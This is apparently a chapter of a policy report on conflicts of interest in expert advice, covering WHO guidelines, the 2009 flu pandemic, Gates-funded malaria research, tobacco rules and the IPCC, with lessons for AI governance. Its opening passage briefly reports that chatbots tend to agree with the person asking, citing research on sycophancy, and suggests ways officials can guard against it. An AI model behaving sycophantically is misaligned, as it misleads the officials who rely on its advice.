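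Chatbots have also tended to agree with the person asking. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, documented this in tests of five assistants, and developers have worked on it since. An official can guard against it by leaving out her own opinion, or by asking once for the best case for a purchase and once for the best case against it. Goldman's warning about polish also applies, since a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

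The ministry can check a chatbot's track record, which it can rarely do with a consultant. It can ask the chatbot fifty questions that its own staff can already answer, such as questions about local benefit rules, in the languages people use. If the chatbot gets the ministry's own rules wrong, nobody should rely on it for the country's data protection law. A good score would be much weaker evidence that the chatbot judges AI risk well.

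Confidential papers raise a separate problem, because a hosted chatbot sends them to the company that runs it. An open-weight model running on the ministry's own computer avoids this, but someone has to install and maintain it.

The safest use of a chatbot is probably to have it write questions. An official can paste in a vendor's proposal with the names removed, ask for the ten hardest questions a sceptical engineer would raise, and send them to the vendor and one of its competitors. Even if she doesn't understand all the replies, she will see which questions each company avoids and where the two contradict each other. She can then take those few points to a specialist at the nearest university, who may have only an hour to spare.

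## What does health policy show about conflicts of interest in expert advice?

A health minister in a poor country can't run a large drug trial, just as a communications minister can't test a frontier AI model. For decades, health ministers have relied on advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, and from drug companies and foundations. They have good reason to follow WHO's advice, because donors often pay for the treatments it recommends. Health advisers have made mistakes over those decades, and researchers have measured whether some of the attempts to prevent them worked.

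Health advisers can usually draw on firmer evidence than AI advisers can. Researchers can give a drug to half of a group of patients, give the rest a placebo and count who gets better, and they have settled methods for combining many such trials. A malaria drug also stays the same from year to year, whereas a company may replace an AI model before anyone has finished studying it. Even so, WHO has repeatedly faced disputes over who wrote its advice and who was paying the writers.

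### How WHO wrote its recommendations

For *Use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (2007), Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim interviewed the heads of 16 WHO departments, or their deputies, in 2003 and 2004 about how they wrote recommendations. They reported that nearly all had called a meeting of experts, but only a few had commissioned a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question by a stated method to keep reviewers from picking only the convenient ones. Only one had graded the quality of the evidence.

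WHO had approved rules in 2003 that told departments to use systematic reviews. None of the directors reported following them, though the rules were very new. But one director believed a recommendation could do no harm because "the top experts" had made it. Another said experts who had to agree usually settled on the least they could all accept, or on the most forceful person's view. A third said some departments had been too close to industry, often because they were short of money.

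Oxman and colleagues also read four guidelines that were very important to poor countries, on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood illness. None linked each recommendation to its evidence. The interviews with directors are fairly convincing because they were describing their own work, and people seldom exaggerate their own faults to an interviewer.

WHO responded in 2007 by creating a Guidelines Review Committee of staff and outside advisers. The committee reviews each guideline at the planning stage and again before publication, and it can refuse approval. It also made departments use a method called GRADE, in which a panel rates its confidence in the evidence separately from the strength of its recommendation. This lets a health ministry see when a strong recommendation is based on weak evidence.

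*World Health Organization Guideline Development* (Sinclair, Isba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this helped by using a standard checklist to score ten guidelines that the committee had approved and ten older ones from the same departments.

| What the checklist measures | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scope and purpose | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Involvement of the people affected | 49.8 | 61.2 |
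| Rigour in finding and using evidence | 30.7 | 68.3 |
| Clear presentation | 60.9 | 78.2 |
| Advice on putting it into practice | 49.1 | 61.6 |
| Independence from funders and interests | 20.9 | 73.6 |

The two lowest scores rose the most. The assessors knew which guidelines were new, and other things at WHO changed in those years, so the committee's review may not explain all of the improvement. Three recent documents that had not gone through the review scored about as badly as the old ones, which suggests that the review helped. But the checklist measures how people wrote a guideline, and a panel can follow every step and still give bad advice.

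Some WHO departments avoided the committee by calling a guideline a "policy brief" or a "meeting report". One director described the process as a "monstrous bureaucracy", and mismanagement nearly caused the committee to collapse around the end of 2010. The approved guidelines scored lowest on involving the people affected and on practical advice, the two things a country with few nurses and unreliable electricity needs most. *Appraisal of WHO Guidelines in Maternal Health*, which covers four guidelines from 2007 to 2011, also found that the recent ones were of high quality but recommended that WHO be clearer about the funder's role.

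### The advisers in the 2009 flu pandemic

On 11 June 2009 WHO declared that a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", had caused a pandemic. The declaration activated some governments' standing contracts for vaccines. Most people who caught the virus had a mild illness, and governments bought far more medicine than they needed. Britain spent an estimated one billion pounds on swine flu drugs and vaccines, according to *Academics and competing interests in H1N1 influenza media reporting*.

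A year later the medical journal BMJ published an investigation by Cohen and Carter (2010), *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*. In 2004 WHO had advised governments to consider stockpiling antiviral drugs. Fred Hayden, an American scientist, wrote that part of the guidance while the drug company Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Roche made Tamiflu, the main drug governments went on to stockpile. Two other contributors had taken money from makers of flu drugs and declared it in medical journals, but WHO's document mentioned none of these payments. WHO was also keeping secret the names of the 16 members of the Emergency Committee that advised it during the pandemic.

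The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) expressed alarm at how WHO and European governments had acted. Some critics went further, accusing WHO of declaring a pandemic to enrich vaccine makers. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, replied in a letter, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (quoted in Mara, 2010, *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

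WHO conceded more in a longer reply, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO defends pandemic actions, says rules need tightening* (2010). It said that all the experts had filled in declarations of interest for the 2004 guidance and that it regretted not publishing a summary of them. WHO said it had withheld the committee members' names to protect them from commercial and political pressure. It normally published such names after an expert group finished its work, but most groups met once and this committee had been meeting for over a year.

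The accusation about vaccine contracts also had a weakness, because many countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Canada, had ordered large amounts of vaccine well before the declaration. CIDRAP News' *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions* noted this, and the BMJ critics conceded it.

A committee of outside experts then reviewed the whole response. In WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), it reported finding no evidence of commercial influence in interviews or in WHO's internal papers. WHO had delayed the declaration until the virus was clearly spreading in several regions. The early figures were also frightening. Of 58 critically ill patients in Mexican hospitals, 41 percent died.

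The reviewers were much less happy with WHO's procedures. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one of its advisers had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO judged that none was serious enough to exclude anyone, and it published the declarations only when the pandemic ended, in August 2010. The reviewers thought the secrecy had increased the suspicion it was supposed to prevent.

WHO's director-general had proposed the review, and Cohen and Carter had pointed out that 13 of the panel's 29 members came from the list of experts WHO uses to fill such committees. One of the 13 chaired the Emergency Committee, although he resigned during the review. The panel held its hearings in public and saw confidential documents, so its conclusion deserves some weight. But an expert whom Roche has paid for years may sincerely believe in Roche's drug, and the effect of the money would not appear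 in any internal paper.

Harvey Fineberg chaired the review, which cleared WHO but asked for stricter conflict-of-interest rules. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011), he described the rules as prevention rather than a remedy for past errors. He had told the BMJ that when experts give judgements to influence policy, "revealing is not enough". The jar-of-coins experiment, in which disclosure left the people receiving advice worse off, supports his view. His panel wanted WHO to name committee members when it proposed them, give the public time to comment, and set clear standards for when a conflict disqualifies someone.

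WHO changed its practice by naming the members of its COVID-19 Emergency Committee from the start, in January 2020. Critics of that committee mostly complained that it had acted too slowly and that WHO had been too deferential to China. Disclosing members' names and payments does little to address pressure from a government.

It wouldn't have shown whether Tamiflu worked, either. Hayden was also an author of a Roche-sponsored study that claimed the drug cut hospital admissions by 60 percent. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, couldn't verify this in 2009 because it didn't have the full data. Pekka Kurki, who had assessed the drug for Europe's medicines regulator, told the BMJ that its effects were clear but not very impressive, and that the trials hadn't shown an effect on serious complications.

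Roche eventually gave Cochrane the full trial reports, and in 2014 Cochrane concluded that Tamiflu shortened flu by less than a day in adults and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Britain had by then spent over £400 million on its stockpile. An official who had read every adviser's declaration of interests in 2004 would have had reason to be suspicious, but she couldn't have learned what was in Roche's files.

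### The Gates Foundation and the malaria scientists

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria department, sent a memo about the Gates Foundation to Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general. McNeil (2008) reported its contents in the New York Times article *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because the foundation's grants linked their funding. He said this gave each of them an interest in protecting the others' work, which made it harder for WHO to get independent reviews. He also objected that the foundation pushed WHO to adopt the results of research it had funded.

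The foundation had spent about 1.2 billion dollars on malaria research since 2000. In the late 1990s, the world had spent as little as 84 million dollars a year on it, and drug companies had largely abandoned the disease. Without the foundation's funding, WHO would have had fewer studies to debate.

Kochi's example was a treatment called IPTi, in which babies get a dose of an old malaria drug when they come for their vaccinations. The first trial, in Tanzania in 2001, found that it cut malaria cases by 59 percent. Researchers then formed a consortium with Gates Foundation money and announced that they would get IPTi adopted as policy by the end of 2008, as D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018) describe in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*.

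In October 2006 the Gates Foundation gave WHO itself $2,157,830 to have international experts assess the consortium's findings and to ensure that they "result in a WHO policy recommendation" (*World Health Organization*, 2006). The foundation may only have meant that WHO should finish the work, but a funder who wanted an open verdict would have paid for a decision without specifying the outcome.

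WHO's experts met that same month and recommended IPTi, although three of the 11 studies they considered were still unpublished. Early in 2007 new trials reported severe reactions to the treatment. WHO cancelled the last stage of approval, and in October the experts took back their recommendation. The foundation had meanwhile commissioned a separate review from the American Institute of Medicine, which some of the people involved saw as an attempt to undermine WHO. In 2008 the reviewers judged IPTi worthy of further investment, and in April 2009 WHO's experts endorsed it.

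The foundation's head of global health, Tadataka Yamada, disagreed with Kochi and said, "We encourage a lot of external review." Chan's spokeswoman said the memo gave one department's view and that WHO's committees included scientists without Gates money. Some scientists who worked on Gates malaria programmes later defended the foundation in a letter to the Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They said most of the money in their six programmes went to developing countries, and rejected a claim that the foundation awarded grants through personal networks without independent review. They knew the programmes better than their critics did, but they also depended on the foundation, and Kochi had complained that WHO could find few malaria experts who were independent of it.

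The record supports part of the complaint, since the foundation plainly pushed for a recommendation. But it didn't get one on its own timetable, because WHO's experts changed their minds when the evidence changed. The quality of the evidence also explains some of the trouble. Taken together, the later trials of IPTi showed a reduction of about 30 percent, half the reduction found in the first trial.

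D'Souza and Parkhurst compared IPTi with a similar treatment for older children during the malaria season. The Gates Foundation also paid for those studies, but WHO approved the treatment in March 2012 with hardly any dispute. The first trial showed 86 percent protection, and the trials together showed 75 percent. The researchers had met informally with WHO and with officials from the affected countries to ask what they would need to know, and no consortium had announced in advance that WHO would adopt the treatment. So Gates money alone can't explain the quarrel over IPTi.

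WHO had by then set up a Malaria Policy Advisory Committee to make its recommendations faster, more open and more independent. The seasonal treatment was its first case, and many of the people involved called the process a model. It went well partly because most of the work was done before the committee first met and the evidence was easy to agree on. Around 50 million children a year have since received the treatment, whereas for about a decade Sierra Leone was almost the only country to have adopted IPTi nationwide.

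Neither committee could do much about the choice of research subjects. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, their foundation emphasized a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but would not keep recipients from catching it, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria*. That may be the right way to eradicate a disease, but people at risk of malaria, such as mothers in Malawi, might have chosen a different project.

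### Keeping the tobacco industry out

Tobacco is the one industry that governments have agreed to keep at a distance. In 1999, internal documents that tobacco companies had been forced to disclose alerted WHO to possible interference in its work against smoking. Its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, ordered an independent inquiry and published its findings, which revealed an elaborate industry campaign to undermine WHO. In its 2010 editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, the BMJ contrasted this with WHO's handling of its flu advisers, which it considered much less open.

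Governments adopted a treaty on tobacco control in 2003, and more than 180 countries have joined it. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and should make the meetings public. Governments should turn down partnerships and non-binding agreements with the companies, refuse their help in drafting policy, and keep people with tobacco interests off the committees that set health policy. The stated reason is a "fundamental and irreconcilable" conflict between the industry and public health.

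Compliance is uneven. A 2017 assessment of governments' own reports by Gary Fooks and colleagues found that most countries had put only some of the measures in place. Anti-smoking campaigners also compile a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, whose 2023 edition covered 90 countries. More of them had worsened than improved since the previous edition. The campaigners want strict rules and are likely to judge harshly, but they base the scores on publicly available records.

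In 2010 the Philippine health department and civil service commission forbade officials to have unnecessary contact with tobacco companies, one of the strongest such rules anywhere. But the industry kept its seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control, because a 2003 law had granted it and an order to civil servants can't repeal a law.

The treaty has no penalties for governments that ignore Article 5.3, and the guidelines aren't binding. The article still gives junior officials a respectable reason to refuse a tobacco company's invitation, and it gives journalists a standard to quote when a minister accepts one. It is hard to say how many people have stopped smoking because of it, since countries that take it seriously usually raise tobacco taxes and ban advertising as well.

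### Committees that adapt global advice

WHO can recommend a vaccine for every child, but each country has to decide which product to buy, at what age to give it, and whether its clinics have enough refrigerators. In most countries, a national immunisation technical advisory group now advises the ministry on these questions. Its members are usually local doctors and scientists with other jobs.

By 2020, about 170 countries had told WHO and UNICEF that they had a national immunization technical advisory group. The two agencies judge these groups by six criteria. A group should have a legal or administrative basis, written terms of reference, and members from at least five fields of expertise. It should also meet at least once a year, send out the agenda and papers a week beforehand, and require members to disclose conflicts of interest. About 120 countries said in 2020 that their group met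 all six.

These criteria are easy to check, and a poor country can meet them cheaply, but they don't show whether the ministry considers the group's advice. A group could satisfy all of them by meeting once a year to approve a decision the minister had already announced. The sixth criterion requires members to disclose a conflict of interest but doesn't require them to withdraw from the discussion.

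The Gates Foundation paid for much of the early work on national vaccine advisory groups, funding a programme from 2008 to 2017 that helped poorer countries create them and train their members. The French non-profit that ran the programme, the Agence de Médecine Préventive, also took grants from several vaccine manufacturers. This is less troubling than it sounds, because the money paid for training in how to weigh evidence, which makes a group better able to turn a vaccine down. But neither the foundation nor the manufacturers would have gained from a programme that taught countries to buy fewer vaccines.

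Natasha Howard and colleagues evaluated the groups in 2018, using 130 interviews with officials and experts in several countries and in international agencies. The interviewees valued the groups because they were independent and belonged to the country. They also thought nobody would act on a group's advice unless the group had close links with the ministry. Most of the groups were new, and the interviewees expected them to need outside support for at least another decade. Nobody has shown that the groups' decisions made children healthier, and their effect would be very hard to separate from everything else that changed.

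Vaccine advisory committees need protection from the governments they serve as well as from vaccine companies. In June 2025 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the United States' committee, saying they had too many conflicts of interest. He replaced them with people he chose himself, several of whom had criticised vaccines. The old members had declared their interests, and the committee had rules for when they couldn't vote. A politician who wants different advice can get it by accusing the current advisers of conflicts of interest and replacing them.

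### WHO's rules for outsiders, and who pays WHO

In 2016, after years of argument, WHO's member states adopted a single set of rules for its dealings with companies, foundations, charities and universities. WHO may not work with tobacco or arms companies. It checks other organisations for conflicts of interest before working with them, and lists them in a public register with details of their funding. It can't take a company's money for a project if the company has a direct commercial interest in the result.

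The member states also asked for limits on secondees (staff on loan from other organisations), who had worried some governments. WHO may take secondees from foundations, charities and universities for up to two years, but not for management posts or other sensitive jobs. Britain's technology department had no limits this specific when it hosted the adviser from the Tony Blair Institute.

The rules are weaker on foundations than on companies. In 2017 WHO gave the Gates Foundation "official relations", which lets an organisation attend and speak at WHO's governing meetings. It did so despite objections from health campaigners that the foundation's endowment was invested in food and drink companies whose products WHO wants people to consume less of. In 2020 a separate body, the WHO Foundation, began raising money from companies and rich individuals, and researchers have since criticised it for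 accepting large gifts from donors it doesn't name.

WHO can't be very strict with its donors because it needs their money. By 2020 the fees that countries pay as members covered only about a sixth of its budget. Most of the rest was earmarked by donors, and the Gates Foundation was one of the largest. Most of the foundation's money was for polio, so WHO couldn't move it to diabetes in a country whose health ministry was more worried about that disease. In 2022 member states agreed to raise their fees in steps until they cover half of WHO's core budget, but the United States, WHO's biggest funder, left in January 2026.

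Money also affects how well WHO can follow its own rules, because a rule against accepting a company's help works better when the work has other funding. A systematic review takes time and staff. The director who thought some departments had grown too close to industry blamed a lack of resources, and several others said they would have done a more careful job with a bigger budget.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

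Disclosure of interests at appointment is the easiest health policy safeguard to copy. WHO adopted it only after a decade and a scandal, and the UN's AI panel published its first report without listing its members' interests. The panel could also decide now which interests would bar a member from working on a chapter, which would be easier than deciding during a dispute, with journalists asking questions.

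The agencies that advise on national AI strategies could adopt GRADE's main idea without its paperwork. A consultant who tells a ministry to create an AI council would have to rate the evidence for AI councils. The rating would nearly always be "very weak". Officials would then know they were getting an opinion, which may be worth having, and could weigh it against their own.

The malaria dispute suggests that whoever pays for a trial shouldn't also pay the people who decide what its results mean for policy. The Gates Foundation is now funding AI tools for African clinics, so if WHO or a health ministry later judges those tools, it should use money from another source. The researchers on the seasonal treatment also asked officials what they needed to know before running the studies, which is a good habit that takes little effort.

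Article 5.3 as a whole fits AI badly. A health ministry needs nothing from a tobacco company, but it may need software that reads X-rays, and the company selling that software may well want it to work. Some of the guidelines would still make sense for any vendor. For example, they tell governments to refuse non-binding agreements, which Rwanda, Australia and Chile have signed with AI companies. A ministry that wants such an agreement could at least publish the text, as Australia did, along with minutes of the meetings.

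A national AI committee modelled on the immunisation committees would be harder to run. The vaccine committees adapt recommendations that rest on large trials, and can start from WHO's reviews. An AI committee in Lusaka would find no trials of most products. It could still do useful work on local questions, such as whether a chatbot understands Bemba, but it would have to produce the evidence as well as judge it.

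The reform of WHO's guidelines also stops being much help here. A systematic review is only as good as the studies that exist and that reviewers can see. Roche had run proper trials of Tamiflu and regulators could demand the results, yet outside reviewers still waited years for the full reports. With a frontier model, the developer usually decides which tests to run and which results to share. A panel with no conflicts of interest, working entirely from what developers published, could be as badly misled as WHO's readers were in 2004.

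Strict exclusion would also shut out more expertise in AI than in health. WHO could find flu experts in public laboratories, and at least two members of its Emergency Committee came from government institutes in Britain and Japan. But most people who have worked closely with the newest AI models work for the companies that built them. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian researcher on drug promotion, suggested to Cohen and Carter that WHO should consult experts with industry ties but keep them off the committees that make decisions. This would suit AI better than a ban, but it requires enough independent people to fill the committees, and there aren't many outside a few AI safety institutes.

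The timetable is also a problem. WHO took eight years after the first results to recommend IPTi and six to recommend the seasonal treatment. The drugs did not change in that time, but a recommendation about a particular AI model would be out of date within months. Advice on how to test any model before a clinic uses it would last longer.

Medicine also once lacked the evidence it has now, and companies run large controlled trials partly because governments made them. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the United States passed a 1962 law requiring manufacturers to prove a drug worked before selling it, and other countries followed. Some governments ask for similar proof when a company sells AI software as a medical device, but hardly any ask for it when the same company sells a chatbot to a ministry.

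## What does climate policy show about giving weaker states a voice in the science?

Governments take part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) while its scientists are still writing, whereas most health ministries see WHO's advice only after the experts have finished it. The IPCC, which two UN agencies set up in 1988, has 195 member states with equal formal rights. A delegate from Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, can object to a sentence just as a delegate from China can, but Tuvalu may have nobody who has had time to read the thousand pages behind that sentence.

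Volunteer scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Each round takes five to seven years and produces three volumes, on the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions, followed by a short synthesis.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Work on an IPCC report starts with a meeting where experts and officials draft an outline. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget. A government that helped choose the questions will find it harder to dismiss the answers, but it can also try to keep a subject out. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* reports that governments have sometimes opposed even the words "fossil fuel" in an outline.

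Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's Bureau, an elected board of 34 people, chooses among them. For the report now under way, it picked 664 people from 3,771 nominees (IPCC, 2025). Every country can nominate authors, but some ministries forward only the names they like. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, quotes the researcher Adam Standring, who says that in some countries "you have to be 'friendly' to the government". If a ministry blocks a scientist, they can ask an observer organisation for a nomination instead.

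IPCC authors write a first draft, and other experts normally get eight weeks to comment on it. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can check whether the authors ignored an objection. Few of the other advisers that governments use allow this. The process takes a long time, and studies published near the end are left out of the report.

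Finally, governments approve a summary of about 30 pages line by line. They "accept" the full volumes without debating the wording. The approval meeting usually lasts a week, with the authors on the podium to judge whether each proposed change fits the evidence. Delegates who disagree move to smaller groups, and if they still can't agree, they can record the dispute or cut the passage. In 2014 they cut a graph of emissions by countries' income group, which several governments feared would affect the talks on the Paris Agreement. They also nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but gave way when its authors threatened to resign.

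De Pryck considers this approval one of the main reasons policymakers respect the IPCC. Governments generally expect that nobody will dispute an approved sentence in later climate negotiations. She also found that most of their comments make the text clearer. However, bargaining can make sentences vaguer, and approval doesn't commit anyone to act. The United States approved the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, then had it recorded in the minutes that it didn't endorse all the findings.

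### The 2010 review and the rules on conflicts of interest

The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group and had no proper study behind it. Japan's government asked about the evidence during the review, but the claim stayed in the report. Critics also accused the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of a conflict of interest because he advised banks and energy companies. He replied that the fees went to the research institute he ran, and an audit found no sign that he had profited.

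The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the process had worked well overall, but it recommended firmer handling of review comments and a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC had lacked for 22 years.

Governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for the IPCC in 2011, and IPCC (2011) records the changes they made to its review and approval procedures that November. Authors and Bureau members must now declare their interests before appointment and update the declarations afterwards. The policy separates a conflict of interest from a strong opinion, which the IPCC tries to balance by choosing teams with a mix of views. An author with a conflict that can't be resolved may stay only in exceptional cases, which the IPCC must make public. The declarations are otherwise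 confidential, so outsiders have to trust the people who read them.

It isn't clear how strict those people are. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) identifies five authors from a Saudi petroleum research centre and one from the oil company Saudi Aramco on the current teams. The IPCC says it checked every appointed author for conflicts of interest. Six people among 664 can't decide much, and oil specialists know things that a report on cutting emissions needs. Campaigners have been authors too. A Greenpeace employee helped write a 2011 report on renewable energy that highlighted an optimistic scenario he had helped produce.

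### Who takes part, and who has influence

In 1990 only 11 percent of IPCC authors worked in the global south, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. The share reached 38 percent in the sixth report, which appeared between 2021 and 2023, and is 42 percent for the seventh. The IPCC gives 51 percent for the seventh, but it includes "economies in transition", mostly former communist countries. Half of the authors are citizens of the global south, but many of these, like several members of the UN's AI panel, work in the north.

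The gains are smaller for the poorest countries. Standring calculates in *Participant Diversity* that low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where about half the world's people live, supplied 14 percent of authors in the sixth round. Britain and the United States together have 114 authors on the current report, while all of Africa has around 70.

The summary matters most, because ministers and journalists rarely read anything else, and its writers come from an even smaller group of countries. Hannah Hughes's chapter *The Politics of Approval* reports that fourteen countries supplied 60 percent of the people who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth reports, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34 percent. Developing countries are better represented on the Bureau, where they hold nearly two-thirds of the seats, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told African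 Arguments in *We're not quite there yet* (2024). But the Bureau mostly manages the work and leaves the wording to the drafting teams.

Delegates need preparation to change those words. They must point to evidence in the full report or to a breach of procedure, so a delegation with no specialists can make only general comments. In an IPCC survey of governments, 6 of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied hadn't reviewed any of the recent reports at home. The share among rich countries that replied was one in eight. The sample is tiny, and Hughes suspects the real gap is wider, because governments that don't review reports probably don't answer surveys. The final draft may also arrive only a day before the meeting, and a single delegate can't follow several small groups at once. When the March 2023 session on the last synthesis report overran by two days, some delegates from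 poorer countries had to leave before the end.

Yamineva (2017), in *Lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on inclusiveness*, separates access to the IPCC from active participation in it. The same distinction applies to IPCC authors. *Adverse Climate* describes how colleagues on the sixth report sidelined contributions from the global south, even in discussions of supposedly objective science. It is a personal account, but it fits what others told Tandon about dominant voices and the difficulty of working in a second language.

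Author quotas can't make up for a lack of research on poorer countries. The IPCC assesses published research, and most of the world's research money is in rich countries, so a Malawian author may find few studies of Malawi to cite.

### A dispute over how fast to go

Since January 2024, governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the next three volumes of the IPCC's climate assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that both sides claim to defend developing countries.

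Many rich countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes of the IPCC's report in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). India's delegates said they were worried about the "meaningful participation of developing countries’ scientific communities" (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Saudi Arabia objected that overlapping reviews would overwhelm small ministries.

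That objection is fair, since a ministry with two climate officials can't comment on three volumes at once. But the countries with the smallest ministries are mostly asking for a faster schedule. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three volumes by April 2028, sooner than anything the IPCC's leaders had suggested. An IPCC author from the global south argued in Climate Home News that inclusion comes from deliberate help, such as networks for southern scholars and regional meetings, rather than from longer timetables. A late report on cutting emissions would also suit Saudi Arabia and Russia, which sell a lot of oil.

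Skea had warned that the reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Early on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027, which kept the work going, but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported. So the islands will probably not get what they want, even though most governments agreed with them at an earlier meeting, according to Climate Analytics (2025). Because the IPCC works by consensus, Tuvalu can object to a sentence, but a few larger countries can also hold up a whole report.

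### How the small islands got experts of their own

Small island states did much better in climate treaty negotiations, where they brought their own advisers. In 1989 a group of lawyers in London, including Philippe Sands and James Cameron, founded the centre that became the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD). When the islands formed the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) in 1990, FIELD's lawyers offered to help. They explained drafts, wrote proposed articles and sat in the talks as members of island delegations.

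In 1994, with FIELD's help, AOSIS proposed the first draft of a protocol to the UN climate convention. It would have required rich countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below the 1990 level by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required a much smaller cut, about 5 percent for 2008 to 2012, but it set binding targets for rich countries, as AOSIS had wanted. The political scientist Carola Betzold (2010) calls this kind of influence "borrowing" power, since the islands had little of their own.

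Later the islands needed scientific advice more than legal advice. Climate Analytics, a non-profit that the Australian scientist Bill Hare co-founded in 2008, briefed their delegations and calculated the emissions cuts needed to meet different temperature limits. The German government paid for much of this work. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, the islands demanded a limit of 1.5°C, but the large powers settled on 2°C. The next year Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters blocked AOSIS's request for a technical paper on the lower limit.

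Small island states kept asking for a 1.5°C limit. Governments agreed in late 2010 to review the 2°C goal, and the experts they consulted concluded in 2015 that 2°C could not be considered safe. The Paris Agreement then committed countries to "pursue efforts" towards 1.5°C, and governments invited the IPCC to write a special report on it. According to Hughes's chapter, scientists had taken little interest in 1.5°C before Paris. The report, published in 2018, projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. This finding matters to countries that depend on fishing and tourism, and the islands' demand was a large part of the reason the research was done.

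One objection is that outsiders were speaking for the islands. Tuvalu's chief negotiator in Copenhagen, Ian Fry, tearfully told the conference that his country's fate was in its hands, and newspapers pointed out that he was an Australian who lived near Canberra. Hare had worked for Greenpeace, which already wanted strict limits. Germany also supported ambitious targets, so it was paying for advice that strengthened its own side. An island government with other priorities, such as money for sea walls, might have received less help with them.

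The islands' defenders can fairly reply that the president of the Maldives, Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, warned the UN General Assembly about rising seas in 1987, and that his government hosted a conference of small states on the subject in 1989, before AOSIS or its lawyers were involved. The islands also asked for things rich donors didn't like. In 1991 they proposed an insurance fund, paid for by industrial countries, to compensate them for losses to the sea, and rich countries resisted anything of the kind until 2022. Tuvalu could have replaced Fry after the bad press, but he was still negotiating for it in 2019. The islands' opponents also had outside help, notably from Donald Pearlman, an American lobbyist who advised Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates.

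Some islands may have disagreed with parts of what their advisers wrote, and ministers in small countries may not have read all of it. Some island institutions have since built their own expertise. The University of the West Indies has seven authors on the current IPCC report, more than Oxford.

### National climate plans that consultants wrote

Outside experts did less for national climate plans. The UN asked every country for a plan before the 2015 Paris summit, and more than 180 had one by the time it ended. Few poor countries could model their own emissions, so donors paid consultants to help. France, which was hosting the summit and needed many plans for it to look successful, supported about two dozen countries, mostly in Africa. Germany, UNDP and the Global Environment Facility, a fund that rich countries pay into, supported many others.

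*The Paris Framework for Climate Change Capacity Building* (2018), by Mizan Khan, Saleemul Huq and two American colleagues, criticises this kind of help. It argues that short projects run by donors and visiting consultants leave little expertise behind, and that universities in poorer countries should do more of the work. Khan and Huq ran a university climate centre in Bangladesh, so they stood to gain from that advice, but they had also seen such consultants at work for years. Frauke Röser and colleagues (2020) reached a more positive view after surveying people who had worked on the plans. They found that the work had advanced climate policy in many countries, although weak political support and a shortage of capable staff held back the follow-up.

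Neither study compares plans that officials wrote with plans that consultants wrote, so it is hard to tell how much authorship matters. A ministry with a consultant's plan may be slow to act because it doesn't feel responsible for the plan, or because it lacks money, which is also why it needed the consultant. A small ministry that needs an emissions model once every five years has little reason to employ a modeller.

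FIELD and Climate Analytics had foreign funders too, but they worked with the same governments for years, on demands those governments had already made in public. The consultants had to deliver a document by a deadline. An official who couldn't explain why her country's plan promised a 30 percent cut would have struggled to defend it to her finance ministry, let alone in a negotiation.

### The IPCC and the UN's AI panel

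The UN's AI panel published its first report four months after its first meeting. The IPCC agreed the outline of its current report in February 2025 and won't publish the first volume before 2028. At that pace, a report on AI would be out of date before it appeared. But faster work gets less scrutiny. The AI panel's short thematic briefs are checked less than its annual reports, as Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations. The panel could adopt an easy part of the IPCC's procedure by putting each annual draft online for four weeks and publishing the comments with its replies.

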